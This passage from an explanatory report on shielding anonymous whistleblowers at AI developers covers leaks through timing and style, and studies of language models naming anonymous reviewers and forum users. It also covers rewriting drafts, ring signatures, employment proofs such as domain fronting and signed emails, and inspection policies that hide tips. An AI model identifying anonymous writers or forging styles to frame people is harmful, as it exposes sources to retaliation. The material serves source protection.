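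The lawyer needed only a matching complaint and a short gap between the two events. Many whistleblowers supply the complaint themselves by reporting internally first. If the attendee objected at the meeting, a report that makes the same objection will point to her. The link would be weaker if several people had objected, or if she waited until more teams had heard about the result. Waiting can enlarge the anonymity set, but it leaves the danger in place for longer.

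The Fifth Circuit ruled that identifying Menendez to his colleagues as the whistleblower was itself illegal retaliation, and upheld an award of $30,000. To win under that law, an employee has to prove that the employer knew about her protected report. Menendez could point to the lawyer's email. An anonymous source would find this much harder to prove if her managers only suspected her and never put it in writing.

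In both cases, the search started when the recipient contacted the organization. The SEC had to tell Halliburton to keep its records, and a news outlet has good reason to ask an agency whether a document is genuine. But the outlet in Winner's case didn't have to hand over a copy that showed the creases. It could have read out a few passages instead, although the agency could still have checked its printing logs. Before sending anything, an insider can ask the recipient not to show her documents to anyone at the company and to check with her before asking the company any questions.

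### Recognizing a writer from one text

Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text from the text itself. Until recently, an investigator usually needed a list of suspects and samples of their writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could name the author of a single text without a suspect list, writing samples or web access.

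The study's largest test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. The 3,342 reviewers wrote anonymously, and neither their names nor their reviews were ever public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, did so for 49%, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for only 5%.

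The models do best with people whose public writing was probably in the training data. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer from 0 to 3. It identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, but none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments from users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, but 2% of those from users with no recent activity there.

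The model's confidence also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On recent public texts, it gave about a quarter of its answers at least 25% confidence, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong and had at least 80% confidence. Someone using the model to look for a source could therefore act only on its high-confidence guesses.

Writers who disguise their style can still be identified by what they write about. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the profiles of 338 Hacker News forum users, with names and links removed, and let the agents search the web. The agents identified 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

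A smaller test in the same study is closer to an AI insider's position. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with scientists about how they use AI. The agents tried to identify the scientists in 33 of these interviews, and they apparently named nine correctly and probably misidentified two. A researcher had previously shown that a description of someone's project can be enough to find the published paper. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) also found that people can be identified from texts after the obvious personal details are removed. Differential privacy, a stronger method that adds random noise, reduced the risk somewhat but made the texts much less useful.

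### Whether this works on a short report from a small staff

Like a safety report, the conference reviews are technical and critical, and their authors are the kind of people AI developers hire. If a researcher has published many papers or writes a popular blog, anyone who pastes her report into a chatbot might be able to identify her. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused requests to identify an author more often than the other models did, but still for fewer than 2% of texts.

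The attendee's report might fit on one page, and a short report gives a model less evidence of who wrote it. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 43% of stories longer than 4,000 words but only 14% of those under 500, although there were only about 30 stories in each group. In a separate set of 398 reviews, it identified the reviewer for 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write.

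Unlike Desai and colleagues' models, her employer knows who the eight suspects are and has years of their emails. These advantages matter most for staff who have never published anything. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a method that picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs. A related method picked the right programmer out of hundreds about two-thirds of the time, using one known code sample from each.

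A list of possible authors doesn't help much without samples of their writing. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested three open models that had only the authors' labels. The best was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates, where random guessing would score 33.3%, and 8.0% of the time with fifteen, where guessing would score 6.7%. At the other extreme, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, had whole books by each of eight authors. They trained a separate small model on each author and could tell their writing apart.

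None of these experiments used anonymous reports by colleagues about the same event, which might be harder to tell apart. A blogger who writes about sailing is easy to distinguish from one who writes about tax, but eight people describing the same test will use the same technical terms, so the comparison has to depend more on habits such as punctuation and sentence length.

Even a fairly weak style comparison can matter if few people could have written the report. Suppose N people, including the attendee, were equally likely to have written it, and her style then makes her ten times as likely as any one colleague. The chance that she wrote it is 10 ÷ (N + 9).

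| People in the anonymity set | Chance it is her before comparing styles | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 59% |

A 59% chance is far from proof, but the company could use it to choose whose laptop to search first. It also means a 41% chance of suspecting the wrong person. Someone could create a false match on purpose. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write Reddit comments in the style of accounts it was very familiar with and had correctly identified before. For 45% of those accounts, it then attributed at least one of the imitations to the real user.

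### Rewriting the report

AIWI advises insiders to remove their writing style from a draft with an open-source model that runs on their own computer. This keeps the original draft away from chatbot companies, one of which may be the insider's employer. An online tool may also be able to identify users from their login. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's coding tool quote the account holder's email address when it attributed a text that person had written.

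Staufer and colleagues built a tool for whistleblowers that flags risky words, lets the user decide how risky each one is, and then removes them or makes them more general. The result is often ungrammatical, so a language model fine-tuned for paraphrasing rewrites it in smooth, neutral prose. In a test on film reviews by 62 people, attribution software identified the right author 98.81% of the time before the rewriting and 31.22% afterwards.

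This is a large drop, but a random guess would be right only 1.6% of the time, so the rewritten reviews still revealed a lot about who wrote them. The tool preserved up to 73.1% of the original meaning, by a measure that compares numerical representations of the sentences. That measure doesn't check facts, so a paraphrase that changed "in seven of ten trials" to "often" might still score well, even if it removed the most important number in a safety report. The attendee would need to check every figure and every "not" against her draft.

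Newer results are similar. Desai and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the style of texts while keeping their meaning. For the set of 398 reviews, this cut two models' accuracy at identifying the writer from about 41% to about 15%. Rewriting protected famous writers much less. Opus 5.5 had identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by the writers most familiar to it, and it still identified 27 or 28 after the rewrite. Gemini runs on Google's servers, so these figures don't show how well a smaller model on a laptop would disguise a text.

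A list of dates, figures and file names contains hardly any of the writer's style. The attendee could also tell a lawyer what happened and have the lawyer write the report in their own style. Either report would still contain the facts that only eight people knew.

### Why AI developers are a hard setting

A report from inside an AI developer may describe something that only a few people could have seen, whereas a report about fraud at a bank might describe something that hundreds could have seen. One small team at the developer may build a particular test, and the company may show the results to only a few others. Many of those people also have papers or blog posts online, so language models may already recognize their writing.

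AI companies have good reasons to restrict access and record who opens what. Fortune (2024), citing the New York Times, reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details about its technology. The company told its staff in April 2023 but didn't announce the breach publicly. Thieves who copied a model could remove its safeguards, and a detailed biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Some insiders have complained that security was too weak, including Leopold Aschenbrenner in his memo to OpenAI's board.

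Good security makes reporting more dangerous, even unintentionally. If the invented developer limited the test result to 12 people instead of 40, it would be harder to steal, but a report that quoted it could have come from only those 12. Access logs also rule out everyone who never opened the file, which is fair to them but leaves the source fewer people to hide among. The developer could forbid its security team to use the logs to look for someone who had made a protected disclosure, but staff couldn't easily check whether the rule was followed.

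## Proving employment without giving a name

Once the attendee has removed every detail that points to her, the recipient may not be able to tell her report from one by a bored student or a rival company. She could send a photo of her staff badge, but that would identify her. A proof of membership would solve this by showing that she belongs to a group without showing which member she is.

Proof of employment doesn't show that the insider had access to the facts. All 2,000 people at the developer could prove that they work there, but only forty of them could have seen the test result. It also doesn't show that the report is true, since someone who saw the result could still misremember it or lie.

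### Ring signatures

In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), Rivest, Shamir and Tauman imagine a cabinet member called Bob who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. Bob signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check his signature with his public key. An ordinary signature would convince the journalist but also identify Bob. If he sent an unsigned message through an anonymizing service, the journalist would have no reason to think it came from the cabinet.

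Bob's solution is a ring signature, which lists the public keys of everyone in the cabinet and shows that the owner of one of them signed. Suppose the attendee wants to sign her report as one of the forty people who had access to the result. Her computer would do the following:

1. It reduces the report to a short fingerprint, *k*, which it uses as an encryption key. Changing a single word of the report would change *k*.
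2. It picks a random starting number, *v*.
3. For each of the other 39 people, it picks a random number *x* and scrambles it with that person's public key to get a number *y*. Anyone can do this, because the keys are public.
4. It needs all forty *y* values to form a closed chain. The chain starts at *v*, mixes in the first *y*, encrypts the result with *k*, mixes in the next *y*, and so on, and it must end at *v* again. With 39 values already fixed, only one value of the attendee's own *y* will close the chain.
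5. It uses her secret key to find the *x* that her public key would turn into that *y*. Nobody can feasibly work backwards like this without a secret key from the ring.
6. It publishes the forty public keys, *v* and the forty *x* values as the signature.

To check the signature, the recipient calculates each *y* from its *x* and confirms that the chain closes. The attendee's *x* looks as random as the others. Every set of *x* values that closes the chain is equally likely no matter who signed, so even someone with unlimited computing power has at most a 1 in 40 chance of identifying the signer.

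The other 39 people don't have to agree to this or even know about it. This is the main difference from an older method called a group signature, in which a manager hands out special keys and can identify who signed. If the employer were the manager, a group signature would be useless to a whistleblower. The other people in a ring may still object to becoming suspects over a message they have never seen.

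The attendee also has to decide whom to list. If she lists all 2,000 staff, she proves only that she works there. With the usual 2,048-bit RSA keys, that signature would be about a megabyte, which is manageable. If she lists the forty, she also proves that she had access, provided the recipient can confirm that those forty people did. Listing the eight who attended the meeting would prove the most, but it would narrow the company's search to eight people.

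She may later want to prove that she was the signer, for example to show that the company fired her because of her report. Rivest and colleagues describe a variant that makes this possible. Her computer generates the other people's *x* values from a single secret number called a seed, which she can publish as proof. But anyone who finds the seed on her laptop can also prove that she signed.

### The missing keys

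A ring signature works only if the possible signers already have public keys that a recipient can link to them, and most office workers don't. According to *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*, the only visible real-world use of ring signatures is in Monero, a cryptocurrency that uses them to make payments hard to trace. The post suggests using Nostr, a social network whose users hold their own keys, but its author doesn't expect many people at Anthropic or OpenAI to join. If only a few joined, the rings would be small, and joining might itself look suspicious.

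Software engineers are an exception because many have keys for logging in to GitHub, a code-sharing site that publishes the public halves. Hall-Andersen's *Git-Ring; Easy SSH Ring Signatures* describes a program that builds a ring from the members of a GitHub organization. In one example, it finds nine keys belonging to six people. The program has had no security audit, and it can't include a policy researcher who has never used GitHub. An engineer whose only secret key is on her work laptop would have to run the program there or copy the key off it, and either could leave a trace.

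### Three prototypes from Harvard

*Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, reports that the lab spent four months working with Psst in 2025. The lab and Psst wanted to prove employment with things staff already have. Nora Trapp, an engineer at the lab, describes three methods.

**Company network.** Devices connect to the internet from numerical addresses, and large organizations own well-known blocks of them. Apple, for example, owns every address that starts with 17. Someone who contacts Psst from one of those addresses is probably inside Apple's network. But the company can usually see which sites people visit from its network, so she can't simply open Psst's website.

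The prototype uses domain fronting to hide an insider's visit to Psst. Her device connects to a harmless site on a content delivery network, a company that relays traffic for many websites. Inside the encrypted connection, her device sends a request that the relay forwards to Psst. Psst checks her device's IP address and gives her a signed token showing that an anonymous user was recently on her employer's network. She can then go home and submit her report with the token.

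The employer sees a visit to the harmless site, while the relay company can see both her address and the real destination. The method has several weaknesses. Small companies often have no recognizable block of addresses, and visitors may be able to use the office network. Google and Amazon stopped allowing domain fronting on their relays in 2018, so Psst would need a relay that still permits it. Some employers also decrypt web traffic on work laptops to look for malware, so they could see the request to Psst. The method goes against SecureDrop's advice to avoid workplace networks.

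Trapp acknowledges that outsiders could get through but says that, in Psst's experience, the risk is fairly low at big tech companies, government agencies and universities. Lawyers or journalists would then filter out false reports. This check is reasonable for deciding which reports to read first but weak evidence for a journalist who wants to cite "a source at the company".

LinkedIn and GitHub can verify a user's work email address. Because anyone can edit a screenshot of a verified profile, the lab's browser extension uses TLSNotary, an open-source tool that produces a cryptographic proof of what a website sent to someone's browser. The attendee logs in to LinkedIn, and the extension proves that her account lists a verified address at the company without revealing her name or the rest of the address.

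LinkedIn sees an ordinary login. The employer sees nothing unless she still has to verify her work address, which sends a routine LinkedIn email to her work inbox. In TLSNotary's usual design, a second computer holds part of the connection's encryption key so that the user can't fake the result, although Trapp writes that the process happens entirely on the user's device. The second computer can't read the page, but its operator may learn when she made the proof. The recipient also has to trust LinkedIn's check, which may be years old.

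When someone sends an email from work, the company's mail server normally adds a cryptographic signature using a standard called DKIM, which helps other servers detect forged mail. The signature shows that the message passed through the company's server, but not that the person holding the message wrote it, so anyone who has received an email from the company could pose as its sender.

The lab's tool makes up a random grocery list. The attendee emails the list from her work account to her personal one, downloads the message and uploads it to the tool. If the email's signature is valid and the list matches, the tool gives her a credential showing that she has an address at the company.

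Her employer sees an employee emailing herself a shopping list, which is common. But the company keeps a copy, and the lab's code is public, so a security team could search for lists that the tool might have written. If one of the eight people at the meeting emailed herself such a list a few days before the story came out, she would be the obvious suspect. The checking server also sees her work address, because the signature covers the line that names the sender. Whoever runs that server can therefore identify her, even if the people who later read her credential can't.

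### Keeping the name from the checker

A zero-knowledge proof could solve the problem of the checking server. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies this to signed emails. The attendee's own computer would prove that the company's signature is valid, that the text is what the company signed, and that the sender's address ends in the company's domain. The recipient would see only the domain. Making a proof took as little as 3.8 seconds on a recent MacBook Pro, and checking one took about a fifth of a second.

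Londhe and colleagues prove that nobody can use the proofs to tell two employees apart if both proofs reveal the same information. But this guarantee doesn't cover the email itself, which both mail servers still have. The paper assumes that those servers are honest, but a whistleblower can't safely assume this about her employer's. Anyone with access to the receiving server could also use the email to make their own proof. A Google DeepMind employee who sent the list to her Gmail account would be trusting her employer to run both servers honestly.

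Companies typically replace their email signing keys every 6 to 24 months, so a recipient may need a reliable record of old keys to verify earlier emails. Some encrypted email providers alter messages in ways that prevent anyone from verifying the text, although the headers can still be checked.

The StealthNote app uses Google logins instead of emails. When someone signs in to a website with a Google work account, Google issues a signed token containing her name, email address and company domain. StealthNote adds a fingerprint of her message to this token (Lisa A., *StealthNote*, 2025). Her browser then proves that Google signed the token, and publishes the message and the domain but not her name. This works only at companies that use Google accounts. Google also learns that she signed in to StealthNote, and her employer's administrators may be able to see the sign-in in their logs.

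Anonymous credentials are a more general solution. An issuer, such as an employer, signs a statement about someone, and she later proves that she has a valid signature without showing it. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that this prevents anyone from linking her proof to when she received the credential. The issuer therefore can't recognize her, even if it sees the proof.

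Microsoft's *Crescent library brings privacy to digital identity systems* presents software that works with common kinds of login token that companies already issue, so employers no longer need new systems to issue such credentials. In Microsoft's demonstration, an employee of a fictional company, Contoso, proves to an online clinic that she qualifies for a workplace benefit. The clinic learns where she works but not who she is, and Contoso doesn't learn that she contacted the clinic. The software can also prove that a credential is still valid without revealing its expiry date, which might identify her.

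A whistleblower could use the same technology to contact a regulator. It would suit a developer that wanted to offer the "verifiably anonymous process" that the signatories of the 2024 open letter asked for. If every employee received a credential on their first day, having one would not be suspicious, and outside experts could check that the company could not trace it. A developer that didn't want staff to talk to outsiders could decline to issue suitable credentials.

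### What people use now

The Harvard methods are still demonstrations. The Applied Social Media Lab calls the network check a prototype and offers the shopping-list tool as a live demo. It is unclear whether Psst has added any of these methods to its safe. Psst asks people to answer a few questions before they deposit information, and its introduction to the safe doesn't mention a cryptographic proof of employment.

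StealthNote has had real users, but by April 2025 most of their posts were short greetings or messages supporting privacy tools, according to BitDegree, a cryptocurrency website. Anonymous credentials are used much more widely for other purposes. *Anonymous credentials*, an illustrated primer, gives the example of Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare and Apple use. The cryptography can work at scale, but whistleblowing services have not yet adopted it widely.

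For now, insiders mostly rely on a person to vouch for their employment. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter against Pentagon demands to use their models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organizers verified signatures and let people stay anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous, all from verified current employees. If the organizers checked names to verify employment, they knew who the anonymous signers were, and only their promise of confidentiality protected those signers' identities.

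A lawyer can vouch for a client in a similar way. This is probably the attendee's best choice today because lawyers have a duty of confidentiality. Her lawyer could look at her badge and tell the Attorney General that the client works at the company, without sending any emails through the company's servers.

### Former staff, contractors and shared accounts

The methods all check for something linked to employment, such as a key, a network connection or an email address, rather than employment itself. The result can be wrong when someone has one without the other.

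| Method | Former employee | Contractor | Shared account or key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring signature | Works if the recipient accepts a list that includes her key | Works if the list includes contractors | Anyone with the secret key can sign |
| Network address | Fails once she loses access, unless she already has a token | Works on the company's network | The method doesn't check accounts |
| LinkedIn or GitHub proof | Works if she verified her work address before leaving | Works with a company address | Anyone who can log in to the profile can make a proof |
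| Signed shopping list | Fails once the company closes her email account | Works with a company address | Anyone who can send from the account can make a proof |
| Anonymous credential | Works until it expires | Works if the company issued her one | Anyone with the credential and its key may be able to use it |

A former employee's proof of employment can mislead the recipient about what she could have seen. Someone who left two years ago could use an old LinkedIn verification to pass as current staff, although she couldn't have attended a meeting last month. The recipient should therefore ask when LinkedIn verified her work email address, but an exact date could identify her if few people joined that week.

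A contractor with a company email address looks just like an employee in a proof based on that address, so a newspaper that relied on it might call him one by mistake. A contractor who uses his agency's address can prove only that he works for the agency. A contractor's lawyer would also need to know his client's status, because SB 53 doesn't protect contractors.

The recipient of an email from a shared account can't tell who wrote it, but the company may be able to narrow the sender down to a few people. If three people can send email from a team's address, the company has only three suspects, whatever the email says.

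### A company agent posing as a source

None of these methods can detect an employee whom the company has told to pose as a whistleblower, because she does work there and her proof is genuine. The company could even invent a source, since it can sign email from any address at its domain and issue a credential to anyone.

Such an agent might send a false story to embarrass a newspaper, or ask questions to find out who else had complained. A recipient can limit the damage by never telling one source anything about another, however strong her proof of employment is.

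One insider could also pretend to be several, because an ordinary ring signature doesn't show whether the same person signed two reports. This is a serious weakness for any system that waits for several insiders to raise the same concern. Some versions add a tag that is the same each time a given person signs, so a recipient can spot duplicates without learning the signer's name.

Email proofs can include a similar tag, but honest sources may lose their anonymity as a result. Londhe and colleagues warn that if the tag comes from the text of an email, the provider that received the email may be able to link the tag to its owner.

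## Checking whether an anonymous report is true

Suppose the attendee's report reaches California's Attorney General, along with a proof that she works at the developer. She writes that a model did alarmingly well in a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the company left the result out of its safety report. She attaches a two-page summary of the test. An investigator now has three separate things to check:

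- The summary is genuine if the company produced it and nobody has altered it since.
- The claim is true if the test gave that result and the safety report omits it.
- The omission matters if the result showed a real danger, or if leaving it out broke a rule or misled readers.

A genuine summary may describe a test that later turned out to be faulty. If the attendee retyped the summary to remove hidden marks, it isn't genuine in this sense, but everything in it may be true. The claim could also be true but unimportant if the model gave no more help than a search engine. An investigator who treats genuineness, truth and importance as one question may reject a true and important report because the document isn't genuine.

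### Checks that don't expose the source

Public records are the safest place to start. *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* (2023), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, includes the case of a whistleblower who said that a small firm was mis-selling loans. FCA staff found contradictory information about interest rates on the firm's website and told the firm to correct it. Anyone could have noticed the mistake, so raising it didn't point to an insider. In the attendee's case, the investigator can read the safety report and confirm that the result isn't there, but this doesn't show that the result exists.

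Outside experts could also test the released model. If it gives dangerous help, that supports her claim about the danger, and the Attorney General can cite the experts instead of her. If it refuses, that proves much less, because the company may have tested an earlier version or one without safeguards. Neither outcome shows what the company knew when it published the report. The company may be able to see the experts' questions, so the experts should mix the sensitive ones into a much wider set of tests.

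The investigator can also ask the attendee questions that only an insider could answer, such as what staff call the test or what the company will announce next month. A correct prediction is good evidence of inside knowledge, and the investigator can check it without contacting the company. The investigator could also ask about a meeting that never took place and see whether she claims to remember it. But any answer that gets out may reduce the number of people who could be the source.

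The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses such questions for the narrower purpose of confirming that an anonymous source who calls back is the same person. Under NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the caller should give an agreed code phrase or a detail that only the original source would know. A correct answer doesn't show that the source's report is true.

### Asking the company without revealing why

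Most of the evidence is inside the company, and sooner or later someone with legal power has to ask for it. The FCA says it sometimes has to use "indirect" strategies so that a firm doesn't realize a whistleblower prompted its questions, but it doesn't describe them. NRC's *Inspections to Review Allegations* (2002) is much more specific. It tells inspectors at nuclear sites to do the following:

- Carry out the visit like a routine inspection. If managers ask whether someone has made an allegation, reply that inspectors can't discuss it.
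- Start close to the subject of the allegation but not exactly on it, and examine the whole area around it.
- Interview as many relevant people as possible, one at a time, and follow up any inconsistencies. Include the source only if a routine inspection would have included her.
- Look for signs that someone has tampered with records, such as erasures.
- Describe any problems in the inspection report without mentioning an allegation.

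If inspectors need to meet the source privately, they go somewhere away from the site, in a private or rental car.

An AI regulator could do the same by asking for every dangerous-capability test the company ran on its last three models. It could send the same request to several developers, so that none knew which company the report was about. This would give the regulator far more to read, and a developer could bury the important result among hundreds of others. The regulator's staff would need to know what they were looking for without revealing it to the developers.

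The NRC protects sources' identities, but it may have to reveal them because of a court order, an urgent safety problem or an investigation into wrongdoing. If a caller won't leave a number, staff record it from caller ID where they can, and tell the caller so. When a report describes a serious and immediate danger, the NRC asks the company to investigate at once. This is quick, but it reveals the allegation to the company.

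### How acting on reports can silence insiders

Even a well-disguised inspection reveals something if the authority never inspects without a report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It has three players: an authority, a company that may be breaking the rules, and an insider who knows whether it is. The game goes like this:

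1. The authority commits to two probabilities, one of inspecting if the insider reports the company and one of inspecting if she doesn't.
2. The company decides whether to break the rules. It also threatens to punish the insider if an inspection happens. It can't see whether she reports, only whether inspectors arrive.
3. The insider decides whether to report.
4. The authority inspects or doesn't, and the company carries out its threat if inspectors came.

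Suppose the authority inspects after every report and at no other time. An inspection then proves that the insider talked, so the company can threaten to ruin her career if one happens. She stays silent and no inspectors come. The company loses nothing by making the threat, because it never has to carry it out. The authority receives no reports and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

Their remedy is to make inspections depend only partly on reports. If inspectors sometimes arrive when the insider has said nothing, the company has to either punish her anyway or abandon its threat. The threat also deters her less, because staying silent no longer guarantees her safety.

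Suppose there are 100 companies, each with a 20% chance that someone has reported it. The authority inspects 60% of the companies with a report and 30% of the others. On average, it inspects 12 of the 20 companies with a report and 24 of the 80 without one. An inspected company can therefore work out that there is a 12 in 36 chance, or one third, that someone reported it. If the authority never inspected without a report, an inspected company would know that someone had reported it.

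If the company is certain that one of the eight people at the meeting talked, and suspects them all equally, it would put the chance that the attendee was the source at 1 in 8. Routine inspections would lower that to 1 in 24, because the company could no longer be sure that anyone talked.

### The cost of wasted inspections

Using routine inspections as cover takes many extra inspections. Of the 36 inspections in the example, 24 follow no report. Some of these may find problems that nobody reported, but most will probably find nothing. The authority also leaves eight of the 20 reports without an inspection. The table compares this policy with three others, again for 100 companies with 20 reports.

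| Inspects without a report | Inspects after a report | Total inspections | Inspections with no report behind them | Reports with no inspection | Chance that an inspected company had a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 60% | 20 | 8 | 8 | 60% |
| 30% | 60% | 36 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 50% | 100% | 60 | 40 | 0 | 33% |

The first policy looks the most efficient only because the table assumes that insiders keep reporting. In the model, threats would soon bring the number of reports to zero. The last two policies give insiders the same cover, because under both a report doubles the chance of an inspection. But inspecting after every report takes 60 inspections instead of 36, so the most efficient policy in the model leaves some reports without an inspection.

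The right amount of routine inspection depends on how much each side has to gain or lose. The 2014 working version, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, gives an example with invented payoffs in which the best policy is to inspect half of the companies with a report and only about 5% of those without one. No company breaks the rules under this policy, so the inspections find no violations. A legislature looking for savings might then cut the inspections that were deterring them.

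Ignoring reports at random is also hard to defend, particularly when one concerns a biological weapon. Chassang and Padró i Miquel acknowledge that governments may prefer to act on every report so that nobody can accuse them of protecting wrongdoers. An AI regulator would probably have to act on every report about the most serious dangers and pay for additional routine inspections.

### Whether cover makes people speak up

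One British case fits the theory. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel checked a company's accounts only if someone complained, and it received about four complaints a year. It then began routine checks of 180 to 270 companies a year, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that auditors had become more willing to report their clients because an investigation no longer implied that they had complained. They call this only an anecdote, because accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time.

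A field experiment in a Bangladeshi clothing company gives stronger evidence. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues asked workers by phone whether their supervisors had harassed them. Some workers answered direct questions. For the others, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a supervisor who saw a complaint couldn't know whether the worker had really complained. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers, according to their account on VoxDev.

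Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5% of workers to about 6%. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8% to about 7%, and reports of threatening behavior rose by 45%, from 9.9% to about 14%. Building rapport with the workers and leaving out which team they belonged to made no difference, according to a later summary by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues. The workers seem to have needed an excuse to give if a supervisor saw their answers.

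An AI regulator could survey a developer's staff in the same way, asking whether the company had left a dangerous result out of a safety report. But the method needs a large group. If the regulator gave each of the forty people with access a 20% chance of an automatic "yes", it would get about eight automatic yeses on average, and anything from five to eleven would be normal. The regulator couldn't reliably tell two honest complaints from that random variation. It would also get only a count of yes answers, without the details an investigator needs.

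Chassang and Padró i Miquel also prove that the amount of wrongdoing can't be inferred from the number of reports at any one time. An authority can learn more by raising the inspection rates for companies without and with a report in the same proportion, for example from 30% and 60% to 40% and 80%. A report still doubles the chance of an inspection, so insiders are as safe as before. If the share of companies with a report then falls from 20% to 12%, at least 8% of companies must have stopped breaking the rules. This method works once everyone has adjusted to the new rates, but it needs many companies. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a change in the number of reports could easily be due to chance.

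### Mistaken and false reports

A report is mistaken if the sender wrongly believes it, and false if she knows it is untrue. The attendee's report would be mistaken if another team had repeated the test and found a fault without telling her. The FCA notes that some whistleblowers see only part of what is happening in their firm. A report can also remain unproven if the investigator can't find enough evidence either way.

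Official statistics rarely separate these outcomes. About a third of the cases that the FCA received and closed from January 2022 led to action, which could be as mild as a letter to the firm. Another British regulator's *Whistleblowing report 2024-25* describes 33 cases that staff examined in detail. The staff already knew about the issues in 12 and investigated the other 21, but none of the reports led or contributed to regulatory action. Protect found that the UK's Serious Fraud Office acted in 89% of cases, while the tax authority decided that 67% of its cases needed no action. These differences probably have more to do with what each office counts as action than with how honest its sources are.

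Treating an unproven report as a false one can do lasting harm. POGO, a US watchdog group, says it has heard of the NRC discrediting a new allegation by pointing to an earlier one that the agency couldn't substantiate. The second source may have had evidence that the first lacked.

False reports are easier to study in a laboratory, where researchers know what really happened. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, ran an experiment with 600 people, almost all of them students at the University of Hamburg. They played 30 rounds in groups of four, with a new group each time. One played an employer, one an employee, one a prosecutor and one a bystander. Each round went as follows:

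1. The employer chose whether to break a fictitious law, which earned the employer 50 points but harmed the bystander. The fine for getting caught was 60 points.
2. The employee knew whether the employer had broken the law and could report it, truthfully or not.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and decided whether to pay for an investigation.
4. The employer could dismiss the employee, unless the rules protected the employee's job.

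Half of the employees, chosen at random, were less productive than a replacement would be, so the employer made more money by dismissing them. These employees had a selfish reason to report if reporting protected their jobs. The researchers compared several rules, and the table shows three of them.

| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if an investigation confirms the report |
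|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Less productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

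As intended, protection led honest employees to report more misconduct, but it also attracted many unfounded claims. Without protection, 71% of reports were true, compared with 58% when any report was protected. Prosecutors responded by investigating fewer of the reports. Employers broke the law about as often as before, so the extra honest reports didn't deter them.

The third rule got rid of most unfounded claims, but Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend it as policy. Real whistleblowers could wait years without protection for a court to confirm that they were right. An investigator might also miss the evidence. In a version where investigations detected only 70% of misconduct, employers broke the law more often than when investigations were always accurate.

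These results carry over only partly to AI. The students risked a few euros, and their reports contained only an accusation, whereas a real prosecutor can judge whether a report is specific and consistent. The employees could also protect their jobs only because the employer knew they had reported. A source gets no such protection while she stays anonymous, so a false report is less useful to someone who is worried about being fired.

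The problem could be more serious under the 90-day presumption of retaliation that Ganz and Koch propose. An engineer who expected a bad performance review could file a weak safety complaint first. The company could try to rebut the presumption, and a reasonable-belief requirement would exclude the worst complaints. But Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that judges may struggle to tell whether an insider's complicated account is reasonable.

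### Private logs and model weights

Checking a report about an AI model is harder than checking one about loans because the evidence may exist only on the developer's computers. This evidence may include test logs, internal messages and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An investigator can't use a website to confirm what is in a private log, and the public may never get to use the model.

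The Chassang and Padró i Miquel remedy could still work if a regulator randomly chose which tests to inspect, as well as which companies. Suppose a developer runs 20 kinds of safety test. Each quarter, the regulator could randomly choose six and ask for their complete records, with a test more likely to be chosen if someone had reported a problem with it. This would help hide whether the attendee had made a report, even though there are only a few frontier developers.

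Evaluators who already work inside a company could provide some of the same cover. If a team reads test results every week, one more request should attract little attention. But the developer can search its own access logs, so the evaluators would need to read widely all the time, not only after a tip.

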